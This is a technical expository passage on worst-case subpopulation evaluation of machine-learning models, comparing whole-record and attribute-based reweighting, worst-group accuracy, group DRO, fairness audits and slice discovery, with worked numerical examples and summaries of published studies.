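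The gap is therefore small if losses vary little among records with the same attributes, but dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies that variation when the groups are small. In the running example, if membership of G is the only attribute, the limit at $\alpha=10$ percent is 45 percentage points and the actual gap is 30.

### Whole-record error rates depend only on the average

With zero-one loss, as noted earlier, the whole-record value is the error rate $e$ divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

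$$V_{\text{record}}(\alpha)=\min(1,\;e/\alpha).$$

This formula does not depend on where the errors fall. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses it to prove that a deterministic classifier with the lowest average error on a data set also has the lowest CVaR at every $\alpha$. Two models with the same average error therefore have the same CVaR at every $\alpha$, even if one model's errors all fall on a single group and the other's are spread evenly.

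The table compares three models, each with 50 errors on the 1,000 records. The attribute values use membership of G as $Z$.

| $\alpha$ | Whole-record, all three models | Attribute, 5 errors in G | Attribute, 20 errors in G | Attribute, 50 errors in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 11.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 6.7% | 10% |
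| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The running example's model makes 20 errors in G. At $\alpha=20$ percent the weights are capped at 5, so G can grow to half of the population. This gives a worst-case error rate of 11.7 percent, compared with 25 percent when the whole record may shift. The model with 5 errors in G has the same error rate inside and outside the group, so changing the group's share cannot raise it.

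Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when whole records are reweighted, the worst-case error rate over any f-divergence ball ranks models in the same order as the average error rate, until the worst-case rate reaches 100 percent. An evaluator choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error rate could therefore use ordinary accuracy instead. For any permitted weights, replacing the weight on each misclassified record with the average weight of the misclassified records, and doing the same for the correctly classified ones, leaves the weighted error rate unchanged. Because $f$ is convex, it also does not increase the divergence. The worst case can thus be found with only two weights, one for errors and one for correct predictions, and the highest reachable error rate depends only on how many errors there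 are.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the tie by making predictions random. If five classifiers are each wrong on 10 percent of the records, with no overlap in their errors, each has a CVaR of 100 percent at $\alpha=10$ percent. Choosing one of the five at random for each record leaves the average error at 10 percent, but no record has more than a 20 percent chance of error, and the CVaR of these chances is 20 percent. This is an improvement only if the chance of an error is the right loss, since each classifier is still wrong on a tenth of the records.

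### Unlucky records and high-risk groups

The tie occurs only with losses that take two values. With a graded loss, such as the absolute distance between prediction and truth, the whole-record value depends on more than the average. It can still point to the wrong records, because a large loss on one record may be due to chance. Duchi and colleagues distinguish groups with a high *expected* loss from groups with a high *observed* loss, which can result from random noise. They link the latter to "gerrymandering" because the boundaries of such a group follow the outcomes.

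They illustrate the difference with a regression on one input. In 85 percent of their population, the input $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is $X$ plus standard normal noise. In the other 15 percent, $X$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is exactly $|X|$. The model predicts $\theta X$, a straight line through the origin, and the loss is absolute error. No such line fits both sides, because the labels rise in both directions from zero.

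The table gives the expected losses for two fixed lines, with $\alpha$ at 15 percent to match the size of the left-hand group. The line with slope 1 fits the right-hand side as well as possible, leaving only the noise. On the left it predicts $X$ where the truth is $-X$, so the loss is $2|X|$. The line with slope 0 always predicts zero, which lowers the left-hand loss to $|X|$ but raises the right-hand loss somewhat because the line no longer follows the trend there.

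| Loss | Slope 1 | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Right-hand group | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Left-hand group | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Worst 15%, weights depend on $X$ only | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Worst 15%, weights depend on the whole record | 1.89 | 2.09 |

For slope 1, the conditional risk is 0.80 everywhere right of zero and climbs from 0 to 2 as $X$ moves left from zero. Attribute reweighting therefore gives full weight to every input below about −0.4 and takes the rest of its share from inputs right of zero. This group has a loss of 1.16, more than the 1.00 of the whole left-hand side, because it leaves out the inputs just left of zero, where the line fits well.

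Whole-record reweighting gives full weight to every record with a loss above about 1.5. Three quarters of these records lie on the right, and their losses are high only because their noise was large. Drawing new labels for the same inputs would lower the group's average loss from 1.89 to about 1.03. The group's high loss therefore comes mostly from the particular labels drawn and would not recur in another population with the same inputs.

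The two methods also rank the lines differently. The whole-record value is lower for slope 1, although that line is twice as bad for the left-hand group. With slope 0, the worst 15 percent of the records all lie on the right, so that line's improvement on the left does not affect the whole-record value.

Attribute reweighting removes the effect of chance in individual draws but not the effect of the average noise level. Duchi and colleagues say that the noise level does not affect which group is worst under this method, but that claim is too strong. If the noise on the right were twice as large, the expected loss there would be 1.60 for slope 1, and the worst group would consist mostly of right-hand inputs, even though no line could do better on them.

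In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues wanted a language model, which assigns probabilities to sentences, to work on any mixture of the topics in its training data. Weighting sentences individually emphasizes the strangest ones. In their toy example of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical, training for the worst case over small groups of sentences made the model give the ungrammatical sentence as much probability as the valid ones. They therefore let only the mix of topics shift. But some topics are harder to predict than others however good the model is, and long news stories took up almost all the weight. To correct for this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on it.

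When the training data mixed news with reviews of restaurants and other businesses, robust training with both changes lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.) The same subtraction can be used in evaluation. In the regression example, the best possible loss is 0.80 on the right and 0 on the left, so after subtracting it, the worst 15 percent for slope 1 is the left-hand group, whatever the noise level. The result measures avoidable loss, though a patient may care more about total loss.

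### The same defect in training

Hu and colleagues found that whole-record weights also undermine robust training for classification. Zero-one loss is hard to minimize directly, so developers train with a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, and measure error rates afterwards. They studied the common substitutes in an idealized case where the learner knows the true distribution and may use any classifier. In that case, training for the worst case over an f-divergence ball leads to the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest error rate on the *original* distribution, at least for inputs that keep some weight in the worst case.

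The other theorem covers finite data and restricted models with a single numerical output. Any solution that robust training converges to is one that ordinary training with a steeper loss could also converge to. A steeper loss penalizes large losses more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. This may help in a regression judged by the same loss, provided the data contain no bad outliers. In classification, it changes the substitute loss but does not protect against higher error rates in a shifted population.

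Hu and colleagues trace these results to the freedom of the weights, since nothing ties the weight on one record to the weight on another. Their remedy is attribute reweighting under another name. The user sorts the records into groups, by class, by finer category or by the time and place of collection, and only the shares of the groups may change. For a chi-square ball that is not too large, the worst-case loss becomes

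$$E[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu(Z))} .$$

The whole-record formula uses the variance of the loss instead of the variance of the group averages. In the running example, the variance of the loss is 0.0475. The difference between G and everyone else accounts for 0.0025 of this, and the remaining 0.045, nearly 95 percent, is variation within the two groups. At a radius of 0.22, which is just large enough to allow G to triple, the group formula gives 8.3 percent, exactly the error rate when G triples, whereas the whole-record formula gives 19.5 percent.

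They also trained linear classifiers in three ways and measured two error rates on held-out data, the average and the worst case when only group shares may change. They grouped the records by class in eight comparisons and by finer categories in four. Whole-record robust training had a higher average error than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons. Its worst-case error was also higher in nine, equal in one and lower in two. Group-weight training had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve, but usually a higher average error. On the *adult* data set, for instance, ordinary training had an average error of 15.3 percent and a worst-case error of 30.4 percent. The figures were 15.4 and 30.4 percent for whole-record training, and 18.7 and 19.1 percent for group-weight training.

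Group training's success is unsurprising, because it minimized the worst case over the same kind of shift that the test measured. The failure of whole-record training is more informative, but only about linear models and error rates. This failure doesn't contradict the gains Hashimoto and colleagues found for users of a minority dialect, since they judged their autocomplete system by satisfaction and retention.

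### Holding the patient population fixed

Attribute reweighting can change too much when the evaluator wants to study a change in how people make decisions about a fixed population. Subbaswamy and colleagues ask how a diagnostic model would perform at a hospital whose doctors order a certain blood test more or less often. If the weights may depend on all the patient variables, the worst case may have a very different age distribution, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the model performs worse because of the new ordering habits or the change in ages. In one of their comparisons, the ages changed substantially when all the model's inputs could shift, but stayed the same when only test ordering could.

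They split the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed ($F$), those that may shift given $F$ (here $M$, the test order) and the rest. The population distribution then factors as

$$P(\text{rest}\mid M,F)\;P(M\mid F)\;P(F),$$

and only the middle factor changes. In terms of subgroups, the evaluator looks for the worst $\alpha$ share of the patients, chosen by $F$ and $M$, in which $F$ has the same distribution as before. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write $1-\alpha$ for this share.) This is the constraint $E[w\mid F]=1$ from the definition above.

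Because the weights must average 1 at every value of $F$, no weight can move from one value to another, and the problem separates into one CVaR problem for each. The dual therefore has a cutoff that depends on $F$:

$$V_{M\mid F}(\alpha)=\min_{\eta(\cdot)}\;E\left[\eta(F)+\frac1\alpha\bigl(\mu(F,M)-\eta(F)\bigr)_+\right].$$

Here $\mu(F,M)$ is the conditional risk given both sets of variables. The best $\eta(F)$ is the cutoff that separates the worst $\alpha$ share of patients with that value of $F$ from the rest. The earlier dual formulas had a single cutoff for the whole population.

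Suppose the 1,000 records of the running example split by age and test order as follows.

| Patients | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, test ordered | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Older, no test | 280 | 14 | 5% |
| Younger, test ordered | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Younger, no test | 540 | 12 | 2.2% |

With $\alpha=50$ percent, no weight exceeds 2. The worst half of the 400 older patients is the 120 with a test and 80 of those without, and its error rate is 11 percent. The worst half of the 600 younger patients is the 60 with a test and 240 of those without, and its error rate is 3.8 percent. Older patients remain 40 percent of the population, so the worst-case error rate is $0.4\times11+0.6\times3.8$, or about 6.7 percent. The two cutoffs are the error rates of the untested patients, 5 percent for the older group and 2.2 percent for the younger.

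Other choices of weights give different answers for the same model and the same $\alpha$.

| Weights may depend on | Share of older patients | Share with a test | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 40% | 18% | 5.0% |
| Test order, with age held fixed | 40% | 36% | 6.7% |
| Test order alone | 46% | 36% | 6.8% |
| Age alone | 80% | 26% | 7.0% |
| Age and test order | 80% | 36% | 7.8% |
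| The whole record | not determined | not determined | 10.0% |

Weights that depend only on whether a test was ordered can also shift the age distribution. Doctors in this example test older patients more often, so doubling the weight on tested patients makes the population older, and part of the rise in error comes from the change in age.

In other problems, the inputs stay fixed and the outcomes shift. For training on data from a distorted sampling process, *Learning from a Biased Sample (2022)* compares a limit on the distortion at each input value with a limit on the overall distortion. In one constructed example, training under the overall limit predicted a lower value for the input with the larger outcomes. In a semi-synthetic experiment and on real data, the limit at each input value gave better trade-offs between accuracy on the original population and accuracy on the shifted one.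 That limit also suits cases such as health surveys, where the makeup of the population is known and only the relation between inputs and outcomes is uncertain.

A conditional worst case does not always describe the effect of a change in hospital policy. Suppose doctors order more tests for sicker patients, and the model makes more errors on them. Giving tested patients more weight then makes the reweighted population sicker, even at a fixed age, whereas a new ordering policy would not change how sick anyone is. The 6.7 percent in the example would still be correct for the reweighted data, but it would not predict what happens when doctors order more tests.

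Subbaswamy and colleagues require $F$ to contain enough variables to adjust for common causes of the test order and the things it affects. If the data include every common cause, it is enough for $F$ to contain all variables that the test order does not affect. If some common causes are missing, $F$ can instead be the order's Markov blanket, the set of preceding variables that makes all other preceding variables irrelevant to predicting the order. The test result does not belong in $F$ because it comes after the order. In their analysis of a sepsis model, they hold demographics and disease status fixed.

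### Choosing the attributes

Depending on the choice of $Z$, the worst case can fall anywhere between the average loss and the value it takes when $Z$ contains the whole record. If $Z$ is the same for everyone, the conditional risk is the average loss, and so is the worst case at every $\alpha$. If $Z$ contains the whole record, the conditional risk is the loss itself. Adding a variable to $Z$ never lowers the worst case, because all the old weights remain available. For the same reason, declaring a variable fixed never raises it.

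$Z$ can include variables other than the model's inputs, such as the label, as when Hu and colleagues group records by class, or information that the model never receives, such as where a photograph was taken. Duchi and colleagues mention image collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States. An evaluator who wants a model to work equally well elsewhere could let $Z$ be location alone. Leaving out a relevant variable can hide a weakness. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* describes a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's error varies considerably across combinations of age and race, but examining each variable separately does not reveal this.

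Attribute reweighting also assumes that, among people with the same $Z$, the distribution of all other variables stays the same. This is reasonable when human annotators assign the labels by looking at the inputs, and $Z$ contains those inputs. Duchi and colleagues consider it too optimistic for predicting who will reoffend, where unrecorded circumstances such as income may affect the outcome and differ between groups. The second clinic with the older scanner also violates the assumption. If G made up 55 percent of its patients and had an error rate of 35 percent, the overall error would be 20.8 percent, above the attribute worst case of 20 percent at $\alpha=10$ percent. The whole-record value of 50 percent is still an upper bound on this clinic's error, because none of the necessary weights exceeds 10.

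Allowing more attributes to shift makes the assumption easier to defend and brings the value closer to the one obtained when the whole record may shift. It also makes the conditional risk harder to estimate, because few records share the same attributes and the evaluator has to predict the risk from similar records.

These decisions require knowledge of where the model will run. Hu and colleagues want users to define the groups from what they know about possible shifts rather than infer them from the data, and Subbaswamy and colleagues likewise let the user choose the fixed and shifting variables. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* leaves the choice to the modeler. When the modeler is also the developer, this creates a conflict of interest, because dropping an attribute or declaring it fixed can improve the reported figure but never worsen it. The people who will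 answer for the model's use, or a reviewer acting for those it affects, are better suited to choose the variables, and they should do so before anyone computes the losses.

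## Named groups compared with all groups of a given size

Evaluators who look beyond the average usually start from a list of groups, such as men and women or six age bands. They measure the model's accuracy in each group and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. This is also a worst case over reweighted data, but with a different ambiguity set from those described so far.

### Worst-group accuracy as a worst case

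Suppose the list has $m$ groups and the model's average loss in group $g$ is $L_g$. A population that mixes the groups in shares $q_1,\dots,q_m$ has an average loss of $\sum_g q_gL_g$. An average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the whole population belongs to that group. Therefore

$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_gL_g=\max_g L_g .$$

With zero-one loss, worst-group accuracy is 1 minus this maximum. In the running example, where the two groups are G and everyone else, worst-group accuracy is 80 percent.

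The maximum allows the groups to have any shares of the population. Attribute reweighting gives the same value if $Z$ is group membership and $\alpha$ is no larger than the worst group's share. With a larger $\alpha$, the worst-case value is usually lower, because the cap on the weights stops the worst group from making up the whole population. A population made up of one rare group may be unrealistic, but worst-group accuracy is also simply the accuracy that members of that group get.

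Group DRO is the training method that minimizes the largest group loss. Hu and colleagues and Oren and colleagues had already trained models to withstand changes in group shares. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the idea to neural networks large enough to fit every training record. They chose tasks in which some attribute usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't reliably indicate it. They made the Waterbirds data set by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds placed over water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. Each group consists of the records that share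 both a label and a value of the misleading attribute.

| Data set | Smallest training group | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% / 60.0% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% / 65.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points but raised worst-group accuracy by much more. Without early stopping or a similar restraint, it gained nothing on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent, the same as with ordinary training. By the end of training, both methods had fitted nearly every training record in every group, so there was almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. The ordinary models' worst-group accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9 percent in all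 three tasks, so the problem was visible only on held-out records.

### Groups that are not on the list

A list of named groups can miss a failing group even when it includes every attribute that matters. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example in which race and gender are independent and each splits the population in half. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people alike, so comparing these four groups shows no difference, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

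The evaluator could add intersections of the named groups to the list, but 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 combinations. The evaluator could instead search a family of groups or cover all groups above a given size.

| Method | What the evaluator must supply | What the result guarantees | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups | A list of groups, and the membership of every test record | Accuracy in each listed group, up to sampling error | A group with a name |
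| Family of rules | Attributes, and the kinds of rule that may combine them | With enough data and a complete search, a limit on the disparity in every group in the family, looser for small groups | A rule |
| Slice discovery | A numerical measure of similarity between records | Nothing | Similar records that somebody has to describe |
| All groups above a size | Core attributes and a minimum size $\alpha$ | With accurate conditional risks, an upper bound on the loss of every group of that size or more that the attributes can define | Records with high predicted loss, often with no short description |

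Kearns and colleagues developed the search over a family of rules, each of which defines a group. The family might contain every combination of the form "black and female", or every rule that selects people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold. The audit multiplies each group's share of the population by the gap between the group's acceptance rate or false-positive rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if no group's product exceeds a tolerance $\gamma$. Otherwise the audit returns a rule for a group whose product does. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125.

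This criterion allows larger differences for smaller groups. With $\gamma=0.015$, a group with 10 percent of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 15 percentage points, and a group with 1 percent may differ by any amount. A minimum size $\alpha$ of 10 percent instead excludes every smaller group and treats all the others alike.

To find the worst rule, Kearns and colleagues treat the classifier's decisions as labels and look for a rule in the family that predicts them from the protected attributes. If a rule predicts the decisions better than always guessing the more common one, then the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, have an unusual acceptance rate. Auditing and this prediction problem are equally hard, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm solves either in every case, even for simple families. Ordinary learning methods often work in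 practice, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search groups defined by 18 attributes in a data set on communities and crime. Because these methods can fail, an audit that finds no rule may have missed one, but anyone can check a rule that it does find.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a 2019 follow-up by the same researchers, in which common fairness methods often satisfied limits on single attributes but left substantial disparities between groups defined by combinations of those attributes.

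The family cannot contain every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified if those people counted as a group. Whole-record reweighting allows such groups. Kearns and colleagues exclude them by requiring the family to have a limited VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its rules can divide a set of records. Estimates for all groups in the family then become accurate together as the data grow.

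### Slices of images and text

Rules that define groups depend on recorded attributes, which photographs and free text often lack. Slice-discovery tools instead represent each record as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar records are close together. They then look for clusters with many errors. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings shared by images and text, so it can also suggest a description of each cluster.

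In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such clusters. They ran Domino and another tool, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen participants looked at the resulting clusters and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then found other photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often with either tool than with a random selection of misclassified photographs, but many of their descriptions were still wrong.

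The number of photographs in a slice that matched a participant's description had no significant association with whether the model really did badly on that kind of photograph. For example, a participant who sees ten snowy stop signs that the model missed can't tell from them how many others it detected. Participants also often gave different descriptions of the same slice.

### Reading off the worst subgroup

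For a search over all groups of a given size that $Z$ can define, the CVaR calculation gives the worst subgroup directly, as the records whose conditional risk reaches a cutoff:

$$w(Z)=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\mu(Z)\ge c_\alpha\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $c_\alpha$ is the level that a share $\alpha$ of the population exceeds. In practice, the evaluator fits a second model to predict the first model's loss from $Z$, sorts the test records by predicted loss, and takes the top share $\alpha$.

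The hospital example from the previous section gives a simple result. The model's error rate there was highest for patients with a blood test, whether older or younger. At $\alpha=18$ percent, the worst subgroup is the 180 patients with a test, and its error rate is 13.3 percent. At $\alpha=20$ percent, the subgroup needs 20 more people, who come from the group with the next highest rate, the 280 older patients without a test. All 280 have the same predicted risk, so it doesn't matter which 20 the evaluator takes, and the last part of the subgroup has no description of its own. (The formula above assumes that there are no such ties.)

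With dozens of attributes and a flexible second model, the records above the cutoff may have little in common except a high predicted loss. They can include groups on which the model fails for unrelated reasons, and each group may need a different remedy. Even without a description of the set, software can compute each new patient's predicted loss and warn the doctor when it is high, provided that $Z$ contains only information available at that moment and not, for example, the label. But a developer who wants to collect better data needs a description to know what kind of patient to look for.

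Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step to worst-case evaluation that describes the worst-performing cases by their features. They examined a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, including diagnoses, age and route of admission. After selecting the 10 percent of stays with the highest predicted loss, they fitted rules of at most three features each to identify groups within that set. Thirteen subgroups remained after filtering by statistical significance and effect size. Nine of these combined several features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

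The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who deteriorated above a random patient who did not, was 0.986 for all stays and 0.81 for the weakest subgroup, the 562 patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease. Adding training records from this subgroup improved the model both within it and overall, which would have been hard to do without a description of the subgroup. An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of up to two features flagged 748 groups, including all 13 subgroups. Most of the others resembled at least one of the 13.

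Each of the 13 subgroups contains at most about 5 percent of the stays, so a worst-case loss computed at $\alpha=10$ percent is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss in any of them, even though the search at that size led to their discovery.

### Selection makes the worst group look worse

A search over many groups finds one with a high observed error rate even if the model does equally well on all of them. Suppose there are 50 groups of 100 records each, and the true error rate is 5 percent in every group. The number of errors in a group varies by chance around 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The highest observed error rate among the 50 groups is on average about 10.5 percent, more than twice the true rate. The probability that at least one group has 9 or more errors is 96 percent.

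The evaluator can correct this by splitting the data, picking the worst group on one half of the records and measuring its error rate on the other. With 50 records per group in each half, the worst group in the first half has an expected error rate of about 13 percent, higher than before because smaller samples vary more. Its expected error rate in the second half is 5 percent, because the records used to pick the group are not used to measure it.

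If the groups' true error rates differ, the group chosen using the first half of the test data may have a lower rate than the worst group. The second half gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's error rate. On average, the split estimate of the worst group's error rate is therefore either correct or too low, whereas the unsplit estimate is too high.

The evaluator can also keep all the records together and require stronger evidence. For a single group named in advance, 10 errors in 100 records are enough to reject a true error rate of 5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. For the worst of 50 groups, a standard correction divides the significance level by 50, which raises the requirement to 14 errors.

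When the search covers all groups defined by $Z$, the second model replaces the list, and the same problem arises if the evaluator fits and tests that model on the same records. A flexible enough model could memorize which records the first model got wrong. The records above its cutoff would then include all the errors, and in the running example the worst 10 percent would have an error rate of 50 percent, the whole-record value. So the evaluator has to fit the second model on one part of the data and measure losses on another.

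Splitting the data leaves fewer records for groups that may already be small. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) note in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that estimates are least accurate for small minorities, where models also tend to be least reliable. They fit a generative model to the test data and use it to produce artificial records for small groups. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates than the real records alone, but the result depends on how well the generative model represents those groups.

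### Whether training for named groups helps

The gains in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments came from data with a known misleading attribute. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, looked for similar gains in hospital records. They used five prediction tasks from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, and grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, selecting the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of DRO. None of the alternatives consistently improved performance overall, in the worst group or in each group.

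The choice of measure also affected which group was worst. For the prediction of death in hospital, a group's average loss mostly followed its death rate. By that measure, the model did well on patients aged 18 to 30, of whom 0.7 percent died. Yet the AUC for this group was 0.73, the same as for patients aged 75 to 90, of whom 4.1 percent died. For patients aged 30 to 45, the AUC was 0.89.

The study could have missed modest gains in small groups. The largest database contained 8,189 black patients, of whom about 2 percent died, so the quarter of the data used for testing included roughly 40 deaths. The 95 percent interval for the AUC in this group ran from 0.77 to 0.87. Pfohl and colleagues also varied only one attribute at a time, so they could have missed a failure in a group defined by a combination of attributes. They concluded that helping a particular group may require more records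 from it, or more informative ones.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined when robust training helps by training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. Many of the algorithms improved worst-group accuracy when a misleading attribute was the main problem or when some labels were rare. They brought little improvement when some attribute values were uncommon, and none when the test data contained attribute values absent from training.

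In the hardest setting, the attributes were unknown both during training and when choosing between versions of a model, so group DRO had to use the labels alone as groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5 percent over the 12 data sets, compared with 59.9 percent for ordinary training. Training to minimize the CVaR of individual losses did worse than ordinary training, at 57.8 percent, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that whole-record weights do little to improve classifiers. The best result, 66.2 percent, came from training a network and then refitting its last layer on balanced data.

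How developers chose between versions of a model mattered more than these differences between algorithms. On six of the data sets, choosing the version with the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst label reduced the gap to 1.8 points and needed no information about attributes.

Yang and colleagues also warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure. If each group combines a label with an attribute, accuracy in a group of patients with a disease is the share of those patients whose disease the model detects. A model can raise this share by predicting the disease more often, but this also produces more false alarms. Precision for a label is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower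 precision on the label where precision was lowest.

Benchmark scores have continued to rise. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0 percent without group labels in the training data, up from 83.9 percent for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Their method still uses group labels in the validation data to refit the last layer and choose the final model. The earlier results in the main comparison come from publications that used their own protocols, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain.

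### Changes inside a group

Worst-group accuracy covers any change in the groups' shares but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested what happens when this assumption fails in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They changed the smallest group in three benchmarks so that its training and test images differed in a way that the group labels do not record.

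| Data set | Change in the smallest group | Group DRO: original → changed | Jo and colleagues' method: original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Upright in training, rotated by 90 degrees in testing | 73.1% → 65.9% | 73.6% → 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing | 94.1% → 91.7% | 95.1% → 93.7% |
| CelebA | No glasses in training, glasses in testing | 89.3% → 59.8% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

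The figures are worst-group accuracies. On CelebA, three other methods that use group labels had similar drops, from between 80.7 and 91.0 percent to between 50.3 and 60.6 percent. For Waterbirds, the original figures use corrected labels. With the usual labels, Group DRO seemed to improve after the change, from 90.6 to 91.7 percent, because the data set labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

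Jo and colleagues' own method allows the groups to appear in any proportions and the records within each group to move a limited distance in the network's internal representation. The limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training records in the group, so smaller groups may change more. They used a Wasserstein ball within each group because reweighting records of blond men without glasses cannot produce a blond man with glasses. The method reduced the drop on CelebA, but the drop was still 18 points.

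An evaluator can look for this kind of weakness if the test data include some blond men with glasses and $Z$ records who wears glasses. Even a search of the whole population at $\alpha=1$ percent is not guaranteed to cover them, because blond men make up less than 1 percent of the CelebA training images and those with glasses are fewer still. The evaluator can instead treat the blond men as the whole population and search for the worst subgroup among them, with $\alpha$ as a share of that group. This combines a named group, which can be as small as the data permit, with a search for weaknesses inside it that nobody has named.

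## How large a shift to test for

After choosing the attributes, the evaluator has to decide how far their distribution may shift, and this decision can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model is wrong on 6 percent of records both inside and outside G. Its average error is one percentage point higher than that of the model in the running example, but no change in G's share can raise it. The table gives both models' worst-case error rates when only G's share may change.

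| $\alpha$ | 20% error in G, 3.3% elsewhere | 6% error in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

The model from the running example has the lower worst-case error for sizes above 62.5 percent and the higher one below that. Whether the model passes a test can also depend on the size. If the highest acceptable error is 10 percent, it passes at $\alpha=30$ percent, with a worst-case error of 8.9 percent, and fails at 20 percent, with 11.7 percent.

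A divergence radius has the same effect on the verdict and is harder to interpret. A subpopulation size of $\alpha$ lets any group grow by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$. In a chi-square ball, that factor depends on how common the group was to begin with, because a group with share $p$ can reach a share of

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

up to a maximum of 100 percent. A radius of 0.5 and a size of 25 percent both let a group with 10 percent of the population grow to 40 percent, but they treat other groups differently.

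| Share in the test data | Largest share at $\alpha=25\%$ | Largest share at chi-square radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

If a hospital expects no group of patients to become more than four times as common, it can set $\alpha$ to 25 percent. A chi-square radius cannot impose this limit, because it lets rare groups grow by a larger factor than common ones.

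### Ways of choosing the size or the radius

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* suggests choosing the minimum group share, $\alpha$, based on the groups that must be protected. Sometimes the modeler can state this share directly, such as 20 percent of the data. Otherwise a known group can serve as a proxy. In the warfarin data, which cover 4,788 patients, the modeler might want good dose predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or older. The smallest of these groups makes up 5 percent of the patients, or about 240 people, so $\alpha$ is 5 percent.

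As described earlier, if the conditional risks are accurate, this choice makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the average loss of every group of at least that size that the core attributes can define. The bound weakens gradually for smaller groups. If the loss is non-negative, a group whose share $a$ is below $\alpha$ has an average loss of at most $\alpha/a$ times the worst-case loss. For example, at $\alpha=5$ percent, the bound for a 4 percent group is 1.25 times the worst-case loss.

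The right $\alpha$ also depends on which error rate the evaluator wants to bound. To bound the error rate within G, $\alpha$ can be no larger than G's share of the test data, 10 percent. To bound the overall error rate at clinics where G makes up no more than 40 percent of the patients, 25 percent is enough, because G's share then grows at most fourfold. Both limits depend on the group's share of the test data, so a group that is underrepresented there needs a smaller $\alpha$ than its true share would suggest. A small $\alpha$ leaves few records in the worst group, so in practice the amount of test data limits how small $\alpha$ can be.

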